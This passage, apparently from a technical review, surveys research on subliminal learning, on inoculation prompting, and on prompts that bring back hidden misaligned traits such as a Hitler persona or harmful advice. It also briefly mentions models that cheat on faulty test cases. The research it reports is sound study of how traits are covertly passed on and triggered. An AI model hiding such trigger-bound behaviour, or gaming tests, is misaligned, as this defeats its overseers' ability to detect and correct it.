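$$\log \frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, $q$ is the trained model, $R$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $q$ close to $p_0$. If a correct answer $a$ was originally 1,000 times less likely than $b$, it overtakes $b$ once the last term exceeds $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. The score on a greedy test jumps from zero to full marks at that point, even though a few thousand samples from the original model could have produced the correct answer.

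This criterion works better for long answers than for labels. If the clinic samples its original model a hundred times on the same message, all three labels will probably appear, even if the model can't tell which messages are urgent. Every correct label would then count as within reach, so no training could count as creation. For a sorting task, the useful comparison is how often the original model ranks the right label first. Li and Liu also offer an argument but no experiments, and they accept that the boundary depends on the budget.

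Tuning can also make deep changes that reduce ability. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how models judge a text before and after post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The models' internal representation of the text mostly survived, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest, but the way they drew on it when asked for a judgement changed. This change involved weights in early layers, so it went well beyond the output format, and it affected the quality of the judgements. In some models, including Gemma 3 and the Think version of Olmo 3, less information was available at the point where the model gives its answer. Something similar could explain why Vicuna judged film reviews less accurately after training on its own labels, but nobody has examined that model's internals to check.

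## Experiments on what training data passes on besides its content

A student trained on random labels gets examples with the right form but the wrong content. A student can also learn something that its examples don't visibly contain. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues had a model with a prompt about loving owls write lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, counts against the view that a student copies only the surface of its examples. Research on inoculation prompting, also from 2025, found that what a student learns can stay tied to the prompt it had during training. Both lines of work mostly concern traits and behaviour, such as a favourite animal or a habit of giving harmful advice, so they are only indirect evidence about a skill like sorting messages.

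### Number lists and a favourite animal

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models. The main teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an instruction to love a certain animal, such as wolves. The teacher continued lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter deleted any continuation that contained anything besides numbers and separators. The student, a copy of the same model, trained on 10,000 continuations without the instruction. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?" The student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after training with the best of several settings.

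The teacher model that prefers wolves must favour some numbers slightly, since otherwise training on its lists could not have this effect. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that Cloud and colleagues could not identify the trait through in-context learning on the data or by having other models inspect it. Fine-tuning therefore conveyed something that showing a model the same lists did not. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, showing a model the data in context mostly worked better than fine-tuning on it.

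It is less clear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) argues that because the teachers in these studies always liked the animal being tested, the student of an owl-loving teacher may have picked up the concept of an owl rather than a liking for owls. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up traits similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait.

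### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. A simplified calculation shows why a shared start could matter. Suppose the student has weights $w$ and the teacher has weights $w + \delta$, where the small change $\delta$ produces the trait. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One small training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, and

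$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and it moves the student partly towards that change whenever the trait affects the numbers. The same weights also affect answers about animals, so those answers can change too. If the student starts from a different model, its outputs depend on its weights differently, and this guarantee no longer holds. The calculation doesn't show how large the effect will be, or whether the part of $\delta$ that the student picks up is the part that affects answers about animals.

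The clinic's student meets this condition because it starts as a copy of its teacher. Some of the seeds' effect on the teacher could therefore reach the student without appearing in any message or label. This is speculative, since the teachers in these experiments got their traits from instructions, added vectors or further training, not from a few worked examples.

### Explanations of the hidden signal

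Zur and colleagues suggested that certain numbers and animals are entangled in a model, so that making "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer persisted without such numbers. They traced it to "divergence tokens", the rare points in a list where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. Masking these tokens during training removed most of the transfer.

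Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked at what changes inside the model. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, its internal numerical state, to change its behaviour. Write $h(s, x)$ for the activations given a system prompt $s$ and a request $x$. The average effect of the prompt about the trait is then

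$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Training on the lists shifted the student's activations in a very similar direction. Removing this direction from the teacher while it wrote the lists eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference. The vector also helped predict which animal preferences would transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector to the untrained Qwen model nor training on the lists ever produced the preference.

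Hadley and Gultepe found this pattern only when they gave the teacher its trait with a steering vector. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without a matching direction. The disagreement may come partly from measurement, because Hadley and Gultepe took their vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the trait prompt itself. But that difference doesn't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to learn a single vector from a prompted teacher's lists.

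The researchers think the link between animals and numbers depends on meaningless quirks of a model's weights. If the link depended on meaning, such as a cat's nine lives, random noise in the weights should weaken it. When they added the same noise to the teacher and the student, the change in preference instead grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model.

At least some of the signal may be how often each number appears. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random from its distribution of first numbers, and models with 160 million parameters kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. However, Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, even though shuffling leaves the frequencies unchanged. These results are hard to reconcile, but they may differ because the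 models were very different.

Number frequencies are a surface feature, so the student may well have been copying the surface. If that were all that happened, the student would write similar numbers and otherwise be unchanged, but it also gave different answers about animals.

### Skills passed on through unrelated text

A preference for wolves requires no new knowledge, so these results fit the elicitation account fairly well. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether skills could pass to a student in the same way. They used 39,600 labelled examples to train a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and a filter removed anything about counting letters or spelling.

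A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When the researchers trained only the attention layers (the parts that combine information from different words) in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%. A student from a different model family did not improve, although it could learn the task from labelled examples.

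No tested prompt raised the original model above 29.8%, and adding worked examples lowered its score. By that standard, the student learned something that a reasonable prompt couldn't bring out. But every test required the model to answer immediately with just the number. The original model might have done much better if it had been allowed to spell out each word, in which case training only made an existing ability faster to use. The teacher had also learned from labelled data, an outside source of information that the clinic's teacher lacks.

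In their other task, the model had to predict the four numbers that a small neural network with random weights produced from four inputs, so it could not have known the rule beforehand. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to general instructions, and the researchers removed every digit from them. A student trained on this text learned nothing measurable about the rule, but the share of its answers in the right form, four whole numbers, rose from 0.1% to 100%.

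The student learned part of the rule only when the researchers trained it on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. The student then explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. Format passed through unrelated text much more easily than the skill did, and the random-label experiment suggests that ordinary training data also passes on format more easily than skill.

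### Training and testing under different prompts

Nief and colleagues showed that subliminal learning depends heavily on the neutral system prompt used with the number lists. One version was Qwen's default, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Another replaced the names with ChatGPT and OpenAI. The table shows how often the student mentioned wolves, in percent, with the setting that worked best for each training prompt.

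| Prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.9 | 97.9 | 13.0 |
| Empty | 1.6 | 18.0 | 19.9 |

The figures for an empty test prompt are nearly the same after training with either name, and the ChatGPT column shows a similar pattern. These figures are probably close to the rates at which the model would mention wolves under those prompts without the training. If so, changing two names removed almost the whole effect. The researchers also recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by applying the trained changes only at the word "Qwen".

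They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The effect was weak when they added very few or very many weights, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with LoRA. Results also differ between laboratories. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, whereas some of Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students named the teacher's animal almost every time, so a developer can't rely on subliminal learning to pass on anything useful.

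### Asking for a trait during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, deliberately used different prompts in training and testing. When a dataset teaches both a trait the developer wants and one they don't, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to every training example, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

In one experiment, the training answers to arithmetic problems were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new requests in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals. In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish half of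 the training data included the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising, so that training has less to change. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 2% without the instruction and 90% with it. The training loss, $-\log p$, is about 3.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Context distillation does the reverse by removing a prompt that was used to generate the data, so training has to change the weights to make up for the missing prompt.

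Two checks support this explanation. A prompt worded similarly to a successful one, but that did not mention the unwanted behaviour, had no protective effect. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training.

Riché and Warncke argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that part of the effect has a simpler explanation, which is that a model can tie whatever it learns to any fixed prompt that accompanies the training data. Rewording the instruction from example to example can restore the wanted trait when the instruction is absent, but it also tends to bring back more of the unwanted one. This matters for the clinic because it trains on thousands of examples with the same instruction, even though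 it has no unwanted trait to suppress.

### Prompts that bring a trait back

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculation often hides a trait without removing it. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions included an unusual formatting instruction, which the researchers also used in the tests. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers.

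They then added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. When tested without a system prompt, the models almost never claimed to be Hitler. This excludes one of ten models, in which inoculation failed. When tested with the training prompt, they claimed to be Hitler nearly every time, far more often than the models without inoculation. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models adopted the persona in up to 90% of answers, while others never did. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger it. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts triggered the persona, so it is hard to predict which prompts will.

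In one experiment, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers under the prompt that had asked for them. They expected training on exact samples of the model's own answers to change it very little, as in the zero-update calculation, so they discarded every answer containing a word that begins with "a". Under the training prompt, the model later gave harmful or hostile answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer triggered such answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

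A prompt's wording only imperfectly predicts whether it will bring a trait back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen models on harmful advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The smaller model gave misaligned answers to 1.2% of unrelated questions with an empty prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. For many other prompts, the researchers measured the similarity between the model's activations just before answering and its average activations on the training examples. They also used an embedding model to compare each prompt's text with the training prompt. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the prompts matched a ranking by how strongly the prompts brought the behaviour back, where 1 is a perfect match.

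| Behaviour and model size | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The comparison may favour activations too much, because Kwon and colleagues picked the layer where the correlation was highest. It also doesn't establish a cause, since a model may be in a similar state because it is about to give a harmful answer. Still, the result makes it less certain that rewording the clinic's instruction would do harm. "Which desk should deal with this?" shares almost no words with the original, but it could put the student in nearly the same internal state. An instruction with similar words and a different purpose could also set off the learned habit, so that a request to draft a reply gets the answer "urgent".

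Training with varied prompts can make a behaviour depend less on the prompt it was trained with. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of their examples that showed only the wanted behaviour and paired them with many different prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted one. They repeated these examples to fill a quarter of the training data. Across six set-ups, the models kept more of the wanted behaviour on average than with ordinary inoculation, and they showed the unwanted behaviour less often under unrelated prompts.

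Models trained with this method could still produce the unwanted behaviour. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found that typing in the training prompt still produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in their main tests. They lowered this to at most 8% by replacing the English prompt with a new token that users can't type. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, also tied harmful advice to an invented token, but even without the token, prompts similar in meaning to the training prompts brought back more of the harmful advice.

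### Shifting the prefix

Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh, in *Research note on window shifting training*, measured how training a model with one prompt affects its behavior with others. They used prefixes that asked GPT-4.1 for anything from a short answer to a very detailed one. They fine-tuned the model on 500 answers of a certain length, usually with a prefix that asked for a different length, and tested it with all the prefixes.

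The change depended on the gap between the training answers and what the prefix would normally have produced. Write $\ell_{\text{data}}$ for the average length of the training answers and $\ell_{\text{prefix}}$ for the original model's average length with the training prefix. Averaged over the test prefixes, the results roughly followed

$$\frac{\text{length after training}}{\text{length before training}} \approx \left(\frac{\ell_{\text{data}}}{\ell_{\text{prefix}}}\right)^{1/2}$$

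For example, training on answers a quarter as long as the prefix normally produced made the model's answers about half as long. The effect was strongest when the test prefix matched the training prefix, and it tended to shrink as the two became less similar.

Large gaps also made the model worse at following instructions about length. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh measured how much its answer length varied across the test prefixes, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio was 0.81 for the original model, 0.89 after training on fairly short answers without a prefix, and 0.29 after training on the same answers with requests for very detailed ones. In the last case, the model had largely learned to ignore the requests. Self-generated instruction data may carry the same risk, because many of its answers don't do what the instruction asks.

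The training prefix mattered much less in a second test, where the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 100 honest solutions to programming problems that each came with one faulty test case. Before training, prompts that encouraged or discouraged cheating greatly changed how much the model cheated. After training with any of these prompts, the models behaved much alike, and they cheated far less than before under most test prompts. Some behaviours therefore stay more closely tied to their training prompt than others, and neither answer length nor cheating is similar enough to the clinic's case to predict how its student would respond to a reworded instruction.
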